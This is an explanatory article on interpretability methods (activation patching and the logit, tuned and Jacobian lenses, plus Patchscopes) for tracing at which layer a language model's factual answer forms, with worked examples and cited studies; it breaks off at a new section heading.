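# Tracing where a language model's factual answers form, layer by layer

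## What does it mean to trace a fact through the layers of a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a capable model continues with "German". The model learned this fact in training, which stored it somewhere among billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To produce the answer, the model passes the prompt through a fixed sequence of processing steps called layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32. Tracing a fact means saving the model's intermediate results after each layer and using them to work out how far the answer has formed. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's output by the computations inside it.

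Tracing can help show why a model gets a fact wrong. The right answer may never have formed, or it may have formed and then been replaced by another word. The output looks the same in both cases, but the repair is likely to differ. A trace may also suggest where to correct a fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first traced facts, then changed the weights in a single layer so that a model would place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

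A model can also have knowledge that it does not state. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions to three open models and trained a simple classifier to use the models' intermediate results to identify right answers. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scored higher. By that measure, the classifier found 40% more knowledge on average, in relative terms, than any score computed from the models' output probabilities (14% more for the Llama model, 57% for Gemma). For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. This second comparison somewhat favours the classifier, which only had to recognise an answer, while the model had to produce one. The 40% gap is not affected, because both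 kinds of score ranked the same candidates.

### From the prompt to the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer begins by splitting the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The split differs between models, and one version of Llama needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token has a numbered position in the prompt. The fact has a subject (Angela Merkel), a relation (mother tongue) and an answer (German). Two positions matter more than the rest. The last subject position holds the final token of the subject's name. The last position of the whole prompt, here the word "is", is called the answer position because the model predicts the next word from there.

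For each token, the model looks up a vector called its embedding. This list of numbers may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The embedding depends only on the token itself and, in some models, its position in the prompt. At this stage, the vector for the last token of "Merkel" contains nothing about Germany, or even about "Angela".

The layers then build on these vectors. The vector that the model holds for one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. Each layer has two parts, or sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions: at every position it computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, and brings in a mixture of what it finds there, in proportion to the weights. The other sublayer is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms each position separately. As Ferrando, Sarti and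 colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set it out, an MLP multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Written as an equation, a layer does this:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $h_i^{(\ell-1)}$ is the hidden state that the layer received from the one below. The term $a_i^{(\ell)}$ is the output of attention, computed from the incoming hidden states at positions 1 to $i$. The term $m_i^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the MLP, computed from $h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)}$, that is, from position $i$ alone once attention has added its part. Counting starts at $h_i^{(0)}$, the embedding. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation,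 that most models apply to the input of each sublayer.)

The plus signs are what make tracing feasible. A layer does not overwrite the hidden state but adds to it, so after the last layer, $L$, the hidden state is the embedding plus everything that any layer has contributed at that position:

$$h_i^{(L)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}\right)$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding the opposite, so a contribution from layer 6 may still be present at layer 26. Because all layers add to the same sum, their hidden states have the same length, and a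 researcher can replace one with another, though the later layers may not be able to use the replacement.

Attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones. In the Merkel prompt, "Angela" comes before "Merkel", so no information from the surname can reach the position of the first name, and the last subject position is the earliest place where the model can combine the whole name. The relation also comes before the name in this prompt, so the hidden state at that position could already be specific to the answer "German". With the wording "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the relation comes after the name, so the hidden state at the end of the name would have to work equally well for questions about her birthplace or her party.

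Information about Merkel must get from the subject's positions to the answer position, and only attention can move it there. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarise how most earlier work explains this process. Attention in the early layers gathers the name at its last token, and MLPs, also fairly early, add facts about the person. Later, attention at the answer position picks out the fact that matches the relation in the prompt. This account is a useful first picture, though the paper's own results complicate it.

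After layer $L$ the model turns the hidden state at the answer position, $T$, into a prediction. It rescales the vector once more (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them to probabilities:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\!\left(h_T^{(L)}\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

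where $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. Because of the exponential, a lead of 3 in the logits makes a token about twenty times as probable as its rival. The final normalisation and the unembedding matrix together form the output head.

The model predicts the next token at every position. At "Merkel", it predicts what should follow that word, which is "is" rather than "German". The hidden state at the subject may well contain the answer, but the answer doesn't have to be ready for output there.

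### Copying a hidden state

A hidden state is a list of several thousand unlabeled numbers, so researchers can learn very little by looking at it directly. In most tracing methods, they instead copy it somewhere else and observe what the model does with it. Activation patching replaces a hidden state during a run of the model with one saved from another run or another layer. The source run supplies the saved hidden state, and the target run receives it.

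In one example, the source prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". For the target prompt, Hochman and colleagues use "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which the model completes with "English". This is a counterfactual prompt, which changes the subject so that the correct answer is different but the token positions still line up. The researcher runs the source prompt and saves the hidden state at the last token of the subject after a chosen layer, for example layer 12. The researcher then runs the target prompt up to the same layer and replaces the hidden state at the last token of "Bill Gates" with the saved one. The remaining layers run on the modified hidden states. If the output changes from "English" to "German", the copied state contained enough information about Merkel to change the answer. The researcher repeats this for other layers and positions to map where copying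 the state changes the answer.

The choice of prompts heavily affects what such a map shows, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Patching can only detect differences between the source and target prompts. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", they suggest patching with an Italian translation to find where the model keeps track of language, and with "The Louvre is in" to find where it handles the landmark. In another of their examples, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find the parts of the model that treat the two people differently, but will miss any part that does the same job for both, such as one that determines that the answer should be a country.

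Researchers use a saved hidden state in three main ways. They can send it straight to the output head, skipping the remaining layers, and see which tokens score highest. This is the simplest kind of lens, a fixed map from hidden states to vocabulary scores. They can also insert the state into another prompt that leads the model to describe what the state contains, as in Patchscopes. In causal tracing, they restore the state in a corrupted run, where random noise obscures the subject's name, and see whether the right answer returns.

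### The layer where the answer "emerges"

To say that an answer "emerges" at a certain layer can mean at least three things. It can mean that the answer becomes readable there, so that a specified decoder, given the hidden state, ranks "German" at or near the top. It can mean that restoring that layer's hidden state in a corrupted run brings "German" back. Or it can mean that the subject needs no further processing after that layer. Hochman and colleagues test for this last condition by freezing the subject's hidden state after some layer and giving every higher layer the same frozen copy. The earliest layer at which the state can be frozen without changing the model's original answer is the sufficient layer.

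These need not coincide. Suppose the model has 32 layers. Hochman and colleagues illustrate their test with the Merkel prompt and put the sufficient layer at 9. The other layer numbers below are invented, but the mechanism is realistic.

By layer 4, attention has combined "Angela" and "Merkel" at the last subject position. The hidden state there identifies the person but contains nothing yet about her language. Restoring it in a corrupted run still brings back "German", because layers 5 and up can derive the answer from the clean name. Freezing the subject's hidden state at layer 4 loses the answer, because layers 5 to 9 still need to process it, while freezing it at layer 9 does no harm. A lens at the answer position doesn't show "German" until layer 22, after attention has moved the information there and later sublayers have converted it into the form the output head requires. So "German"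 emerges at layer 4, 9 or 22 of the same model on the same prompt, depending on how it is traced, and a layer number means little without the method, the token position and the criterion for success.

The sufficient layer, here layer 9, marks where processing at the subject's own positions is finished. The hidden state there may still not contain "German", because MLPs at the answer position might later turn something less specific about Merkel into the name of a language. Hochman and colleagues note that "retrieval" has no agreed definition and could mean a gradual build-up over many layers or the arrival at one particular state.

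Real measurements do differ in this way. Across 2,000 prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly, Hochman and colleagues found an average sufficient layer of 4.61 out of 32, at the subject's positions. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) applied the simplest lens to several families of models and compared the score of the memorised answer with that of a rival answer supplied in the prompt. The two scores separated decisively only in the second half of the network. The comparison between the studies is rough because the prompts and most of the models differ, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

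A single example from Lincroft and colleagues shows the same thing. They took the hidden state at "Tower" after layer 20 in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. A lens applied to that state ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. When they copied the state into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the output changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Dating the arrival of "Paris" by when the lens first ranks it at the top would therefore give too late a layer.

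The opposite error is also possible. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports a relevant pattern for a different kind of information, a model's estimate of how expert its conversation partner is. A trained classifier detected the estimate best at layer 8, but intervening on it there had no effect on the model's behaviour. Interventions began to affect behaviour only near layer 36.

Whether a fact is readable at a given layer also depends on the decoder. *MicroLens* (2026) tested questions that lead from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, such as from Dallas to Texas to Austin. At the city's token, the simplest lens ranked the state among its top five words from layer 22. The Jacobian lens, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as estimating how a hidden state will influence later output, did so from about layer 7.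 Replacing Texas with California in the hidden state at "Dallas" changed the model's answer to Sacramento, so the model was using the state information at that position. Both lenses could also read the state at the last token of the prompt, but making the same replacement there did not change the answer from Austin.

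## How can a hidden state be turned straight into an answer?

The most direct method skips every layer that remains. A researcher runs the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", saves the hidden state at the answer position after some layer $\ell$, and copies it over the hidden state that the last layer produces at the same position. Only the output head still has to run:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}\!\left(h^{(\ell)}\right) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\!\left(h^{(\ell)}\right)\right)$$

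The logit lens turns a hidden state straight into a prediction, with no training. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced it in *interpreting GPT*. The lens sets everything the later layers would add to the residual stream to zero, so its output is the prediction the model would make if those layers did nothing. It is a special case of activation patching in which the source and target runs share a prompt and differ only in the layer.

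In this invented example, the vocabulary has two words, each hidden state has two numbers, and normalisation is ignored. The row of the unembedding matrix for "German" is (2, 0) and the row for "English" is (0, 2). After an early layer, the hidden state at the answer position is (0.5, 1.0). "German" then gets a logit of 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 1.0 = 1 and "English" gets 2, so the probability of "German" is $e^1/(e^1+e^2)$, or 0.27. After a later layer, the state is (1.5, 0.5), so the logits are 3 and 1 and the probability of "German" is 0.88. The layers in between added (1.0, −0.5) to the hidden state, which made "German" more likely than "English".

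On the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, nostalgebraist found that the lens gave nonsense in some of the earliest layers, then words of roughly the right kind, then better guesses that gradually approached the final output. After the words "model with 175", for example, the lens gave "million" at an intermediate layer, but the final output was a comma. The same post also gives a reason for caution in using the lens to identify the layer where a fact forms. When a text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began the phrase again, the model correctly repeated "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the very last layers, even though it appeared earlier in the prompt.

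### Why the lens fails in early layers

The logit lens assumes that an intermediate layer represents "German" in the same direction as the last layer does. Nothing in a transformer guarantees this. nostalgebraist imagines a model in which each layer first rotates its input vector arbitrarily. Such a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 and lose no information, yet the lens would produce gibberish.

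In the toy example, suppose an early layer stores its evidence for "German" in the second number instead of the first, so that the hidden state is (0.5, 1.5). The lens gives "German" a probability of 0.12, because the output head takes its evidence for "German" from the first number. A matrix that swaps the two numbers before the unembedding step would raise the probability to 0.88.

The logit lens can work because real models do not rotate their states at random from layer to layer. Each layer adds to its input, so most of the vector stays the same by default. Training usually also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These pressures keep the layers more closely aligned in some models than in others. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gave no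 sensible predictions for one text before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just received.

Even where its output looks sensible, the lens is biased towards some words. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and compared them with the model's average final predictions. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, were only 0.0068 bits apart. So a high score for "German" at layer 10 might reflect the lens's general bias towards that word at that layer.

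They attribute the failures partly to drift, meaning that the statistical pattern of the hidden states changes steadily with depth, and often sharply at the final layer. A few very large components of the vector, which appear in some layers and not in others, add to the problem. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, however, Shone and Dunlap (2026) moved the outputs of individual MLP neurons to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. The two findings are probably compatible, because individual contributions can keep their meaning while their sum, which the lens decodes, changes too much for the output head to handle.

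### The tuned lens

If the coordinates differ between layers, one remedy is to learn a translation. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues inserts a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ before the output head, with a separate pair for each layer:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\!\left(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell\right)\right)$$

The matrix corrects the change of coordinates. The constant stands in for what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. The model's own weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, so that the lens comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction $p$:

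$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_{\ell,k}}\right]$$

The sum is the KL divergence from before, taken over every token $k$ in the vocabulary, and the expectation is over ordinary text. Belrose and colleagues trained each translator for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the translators predicted text much better than the logit lens and were far less biased towards particular words.

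The translator is trained to match the model's output, even when that output is wrong, so training doesn't push it to learn facts that the model lacks. But it can still do computation that the model would do in later layers. Suppose that a hidden state contains "Germany" and, separately, a sign that the next word will be a language. The model may need ten more layers to combine the two. A translator trained on many such states can combine them immediately and rank "German" first, which makes the answer seem to form earlier than it does.

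The constant vector carries a similar risk. In the toy example, a translator that multiplies every state by zero and adds (1.5, 0.5) gives "German" a probability of 0.88 whatever the prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the layers, the learned matrix barely changed the state, and almost all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from the constant, which is the same for every prompt.

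They also looked at a prompt that the model answers with "red" after identifying the planet Mars. The tuned lens gave "red" as its top word from early in the middle layers onward, while the logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens uses early signals to predict the type of word the answer will be, then gives the most likely word of that type at every layer.

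Belrose and colleagues did find evidence that the tuned lens's translators rely on information the model uses. They identified the directions in the hidden state that most affect the tuned lens and removed them from the model's own states. These directions tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too. But this doesn't show at which layer the model itself combines the information. The tuned lens is the best of the three methods here for predicting the output early, but this is also a reason to distrust it for finding the layer where a fact forms, because a translator may combine the information before the model does.

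### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed another correction, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026. It also puts a matrix between the hidden state and the output head, but obtains the matrix by measuring how small changes at layer $\ell$ propagate through the rest of the model. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run a prompt through the model and save the hidden states at every layer and position.
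2. Compute how a tiny change in the layer-$\ell$ state at position $t$ would alter the final-layer state at that position and at each later position $t'$. The result is a table of derivatives, called a Jacobian, with one entry for every pair of an input number and an output number.
3. Average these tables over all pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. This gives a single matrix for the layer:

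$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\!\left[\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{t}}\right]$$

4. Multiply the hidden state of interest by this matrix and pass the result to the output head:

$$\mathrm{JLens}\!\left(h^{(\ell)}\right) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\!\left(J_\ell h^{(\ell)}\right)\right)$$

The first three steps are needed only once per model. The version used for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stops the derivatives one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes made the output noisier. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. The two formulas therefore agree at the last layer, where $J_\ell$ is the identity, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out.

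The averaging in step 3 matters because, as Gurnee and colleagues explain, a derivative from one prompt mixes what a hidden state represents with how the model uses it in that prompt. In an invented example, a direction in the hidden state stands for Germany. Strengthening it would make "German" more likely in a prompt about Merkel's mother tongue, "Berlin" in a question about capitals, and perhaps "sausage" in a recipe. Averaging over a thousand unrelated texts should largely cancel these prompt-specific effects, leaving the tendency to say "Germany" or closely related words. So when used to trace facts, the Jacobian lens may well show a concept on the way to the answer before it shows the answer itself.

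There is also a mathematical reason to expect a sensible result from an average of derivatives. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects it to the best linear prediction of the output from the hidden state. The link is a version of Stein's lemma, which holds for a vector $x$ with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\nabla g(x)\right] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[g(x)\,(x-\mu)\right]$$

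Here $x$ is the hidden state, $\mu$ its mean and $\Sigma$ its covariance, and $g$ is any one number in the output. The left side is the average derivative, and the right side is the slope that an ordinary least-squares fit would find. Actual hidden states are not Gaussian, so the two sides are only approximately equal, and the paper derives the terms by which they differ.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to work out a known intermediate concept, such as Mars in the example above, that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two lenses did on every set. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on questions with several steps of recall and large on multilingual prompts, arithmetic and rhyme. The tuned lens came last. The Jacobian lens outperformed the other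 two even when fitted on only 10 prompts.

The order reversed for agreement with the model's next-token prediction. The tuned lens did best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worst through most of the network. This follows from the methods' different purposes. It also limits how much the first comparison can help someone trace a simple fact, because a lens's success at finding Mars is only indirect evidence that it can show how close the answer position is to outputting "German".

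The Jacobian lens has a clearer advantage at the last subject position. When applied to "Merkel", the logit lens mostly gives candidates for the next word. The Jacobian lens includes effects on all later positions, so it can reveal information that the model uses only later. This may help explain why, in *MicroLens*, Texas appeared at the token "Dallas" some fifteen layers earlier with the Jacobian lens than with the logit lens.

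### Where in the model the Jacobian lens works

The top words shown by the Jacobian lens change with depth. Gurnee and colleagues number the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 100. Up to about 38, the top words are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. From about 38 to 92, they tend to name concepts relevant to the task. In the last few layers, they turn into the next token.

One of Gurnee and colleagues' examples shows the later part of this sequence. The model had to copy a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly on a wall while evaluating 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation. They applied the lens partway through the word "crookedly". The top words went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then to the correct result, "seven". In the final layers, "seven" was replaced by "edly", the text the model was about to write. For a factual prompt, this means an answer can be readable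 at a middle layer and gone by the end if the model is about to write something else first.

The noise in the first third may arise because the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or because the lens fails to decode what they contain. To look for a change at the boundary without relying on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and measured how close the hidden state was to that of each country alone. In early layers, the hidden state shifted smoothly with the blend. From around depth 38, it stayed near one country's state or the other's and switched abruptly between them. Something in the model therefore changes at that depth, but the earlier states could still contain the concept.

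The boundaries vary between models. For Llama-3.3-70B, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) places the usable range at layers 34 to 75 of 80, or about 43% to 94% of the depth, which is close to the range in Claude. The paper set this range before running its main tests, using properties of the lens and separate text. In *J-space, open models*, Elie also reports an early, a middle and a late block in open models, including one with only 1.7 billion parameters. An AI agent largely designed, ran and wrote up those experiments.

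Elie's measurements probably explain the turn at the end. In six open models, at most a quarter of the effect of a small change in the hidden state at one position carried over to the next, and in the deepest layers only 3–6% did. A change made that late can affect little except the token the model is about to produce. The same experiments found that the lens depends on the texts used for the average, so two lenses for the same model may give different layer numbers.

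### Tests on open models

Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so outside researchers have tested the Jacobian lens on models they can download. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example from a model of the same name and size. The prompt asked the model to think of a sport without naming it, and the model wrote of a boot striking a "sphere". At layer 42, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54. For the same hidden state, the logit lens produced fragments of punctuation with probabilities of about 0.001. The paper chose this example to illustrate the pattern, so it is weak evidence of how large the difference between the lenses usually is.

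*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, follows the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" through the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B. At the answer position, the logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. The logit lens alone would therefore suggest that the model identified the animal about five layers later than the Jacobian lens indicates.

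*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* fitted the Jacobian lens to GPT-2 on 30 and then 150 sequences, and it performed worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Leaving the first 32 tokens of each sequence out of the average improved its typical rank at early layers from 8,320 to 408, which was still about a hundred times worse than the logit lens. Too little data seems an unlikely explanation, since 10 prompts were enough on Claude. The logit lens was discovered on GPT-2, whose layers may share coordinates well enough that an averaged correction adds more noise than it removes.

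Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives, which corrupt a plain average. Their J++ lens sorts hidden states into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and combines these using learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. The result is still one matrix per layer. In their tests, the J++ lens revealed intermediate concepts more reliably than the original lens and the R-lens, another variant that changes how the derivatives are computed. They present the work as preliminary.

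Researchers need common tests to compare the many variants in use. WorkspaceBench (2026) is a benchmark for what mischief (2026), in *the logit lens zoo*, calls global workspace lenses. The term comes from the paper by Gurnee and colleagues, who argue that a model keeps a small set of concepts available for reasoning and report, much like the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness. These lenses aim to list those concepts. A lens can do that well and still misidentify the layer where a final answer forms, for the same reason given earlier for distinguishing the Jacobian lens from the tuned lens. To trace "German", a researcher would do better to choose a lens by its record on single-step facts with known answers.

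### How to read a lens curve

Applying a lens at every layer gives a curve, usually of the answer's rank or probability against depth. The invented values below are for "German" at the answer position of the Merkel prompt in a 32-layer model.

| Layer | Top word | Rank of "German" | Probability of "German" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | the | 310 | 0.0001 |
| 18 | German | 1 | 0.04 |
| 20 | her | 6 | 0.02 |
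| 22 | German | 1 | 0.15 |
| 24 | German | 1 | 0.62 |
| 26 | German | 1 | 0.81 |

"German" first becomes the top prediction at layer 18, remains the top prediction from layer 22 onward, and passes a probability of one half at layer 24. A paper could report any of these three layers as the one where the answer emerges.

Because the vocabulary is so large, a word can rank high with a low probability. At layer 18, "German" ranks first with only 4%. A word can also have a probability of 0.4 and rank second. Rank is usually more informative in the middle layers, where the answer may be third or tenth among tens of thousands of tokens while its probability is still close to zero. A lens probability, such as 0.15 at layer 22, depends on how well the hidden state suits the output head, and the biases that Belrose and colleagues measured affect it directly, so it is not the model's confidence at that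 layer.

They affect rank too. In the GPT-2 replication, the Jacobian lens at one stage appeared to win on a rank-based measure because it favoured commas, spaces and other common tokens whatever the text. Only nine different words came first across 60 prompts. A counterfactual prompt is an easy way to check for this. If "German" also ranks near the top at layer 18 when the subject is Bill Gates, its rank there is not evidence about Merkel.

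First appearance is a weak criterion because the answer has another chance to meet it at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues counted a concept as found if it ranked high enough at any layer. That is reasonable for comparing lenses, which all get the same number of chances, but it is a poor way to locate the layer where an answer forms. A stable lead, meaning the first layer from which the answer stays on top to the end, filters out brief appearances like the one at layer 18. But it also rejects an answer that was clearly readable and then gave way to the next token, as "seven" did. The choice of measure can matter a great deal. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), two measures based on the Jacobian lens put the peak depth about fifteen layers apart.

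Answers of more than one token are another problem. All three lenses score single tokens, as Barez and colleagues note, so at the answer position they can show only how an answer begins. For a question that depends on photosynthesis, the closest token the Jacobian lens produced in Claude was "phot". Such a fragment is often easy to recognise, but "New" could be the start of New York, New Delhi or New Zealand, and a curve for "New" would not show which of them the model had retrieved. Many studies avoid the problem by using only facts whose answers are single tokens, which biases the evidence towards short, common names.

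Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around the single-token limit with a method they call the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The average hidden state at the end of these passages, compared with the average for all the other words, gives a direction for that word, however many tokens it has. When the researchers asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and replaced the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". The same swap failed when it used only the first token of each name. But the method learns each direction from contexts in which the model is about to output the word, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that it shares some of the tuned lens's faults.

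## How can the model be made to describe its own hidden state in words?

The lenses score only single tokens, so a researcher who wants a whole phrase can copy the hidden state into a second prompt and have the model describe it. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) built a general framework around this idea in *Patchscopes* and call each such experiment a Patchscope.

### Patchscopes

On the source side, a Patchscope has a prompt, a token position $i$ and a layer $\ell$, which together pick out the hidden state to inspect. On the target side it has another prompt, a position $i^*$ and a layer $\ell^*$, which fix where the state goes. An optional map $f$ can transform the vector on the way:

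$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{(\ell^*)} \leftarrow f\!\left(h_i^{(\ell)}\right)$$

The bar marks the target run. Often $f$ leaves the vector unchanged, but it can be a learned matrix, which helps when the target run uses a different model. The logit lens is the case where $\ell^*$ is the last layer, which makes the target prompt irrelevant. If $\ell^*$ is an earlier layer, the remaining layers of the target run can process the copied state.

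To trace how a model identifies a person, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a target prompt with three examples that set up a pattern of a name followed by a description. The prompt begins "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", continues with a similar entry for Samsung, and ends with the placeholder "x". The source prompt was "Diana, Princess of Wales", and they took the hidden state from its last token, "Wales". They replaced the state of "x" after layer 1 with the state of "Wales" after layer 1 and let the model continue the text. They then repeated this for layer 2, layer 3 and so on.

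With Vicuna 13B, the states from layers 1 and 2 produced a description of a country in the United Kingdom, and the state from layer 3 produced one of a country in Europe. The description changed to a title held by female sovereigns at layer 4, and to the title of the Prince of Wales's wife at layer 5. At layer 6, the description named Diana and included her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles.

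The early states at "Wales" mostly reflect that one word. Attention then adds information from "Princess" and finally from "Diana", so the description takes in the name from right to left. The target prompt doesn't mention Diana, so attention in the target run can't get information about her from that prompt. If she appears in the output at layer 6 but not at layer 5, the state probably gained some information about her between those layers. But a model might also produce the name of the most famous holder of the title from "Princess of Wales" alone, so decoded text needs separate tests of what the decoder adds.

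For a larger test, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. They scored the word overlap between the descriptions from the first ten layers and Wikipedia's. The overlap rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. Rare subjects scored much lower than popular ones.

The fall after layer 5 can happen even if the hidden state still identifies the subject. When the patch goes in at layer 7, the letter "x" has already passed through layers 1 to 6, and the tokens that the model generates next can still attend to those earlier states. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. For "Paris Hilton", the descriptions changed over the first six layers from a kind of pasta to Hilton Hotels to the right person. From layer 7 onward, the model described a placeholder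 or a variable instead.

Patching into the first layer of the target run avoids most of this problem. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (2024), Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues did this for every source layer of a 40-layer model and had another language model grade the descriptions. They found that the model typically identifies a subject before layer 20. This is a much looser limit than the peak at layer 5, and either the target layer or the grading could explain the difference.

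A Patchscope can also estimate the next word from the hidden state at the answer position. The target prompt is a series of repetitions, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and the model should repeat whatever the state at "?" stands for. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this method on four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. From layer 10 upward, the Patchscope matched the model's final prediction more often than the logit lens or a simplified tuned lens did, with gains of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. Below layer 10, it did no better than the logit lens.

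### Asking for a particular fact

To extract a particular fact about a subject, the researcher changes the target prompt. For example, to get the answer "New York City", the researcher could use the prompt "The largest city in x" and replace the hidden state of "x" with the one from the last token of "United States". Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using 1,453 examples covering twelve kinds of fact. They kept only facts that the model could complete when prompted normally. For comparison, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the answer from the same hidden state.

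The Patchscope did significantly better than the probe on six of the twelve tasks, averaged over source layers. It correctly identified a company's chief executive in 47.8% of cases, against 5.0% for the probe, and a country's currency in 51.0%, against 17.7%. The probe was clearly better on one task, naming the broader category of an object (65.6% against 54.8%).

The comparison favours the Patchscope. Its answer to an example counted as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in the first 20 tokens for at least one target layer, while the probe had a single guess. Half the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples to train a probe on. Nearly every company has a different chief executive, so a classifier trained on that relation has little chance of learning the name it needs.

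For tracing, it matters more that the target prompt supplies the relation. The hidden state only has to identify the United States, because the rest of the target run can recall its largest city as it would for an ordinary question. A success at layer 3 therefore shows that the subject is recognisable there, but the state may contain nothing specific to New York. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also note that the method shows the model can derive the attribute from the state, which doesn't have to contain it explicitly.

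Accuracy was lower for states from late source layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that these states shift towards predicting the next word, which makes the attribute harder to extract but doesn't necessarily remove it.

### Tracing a whole claim

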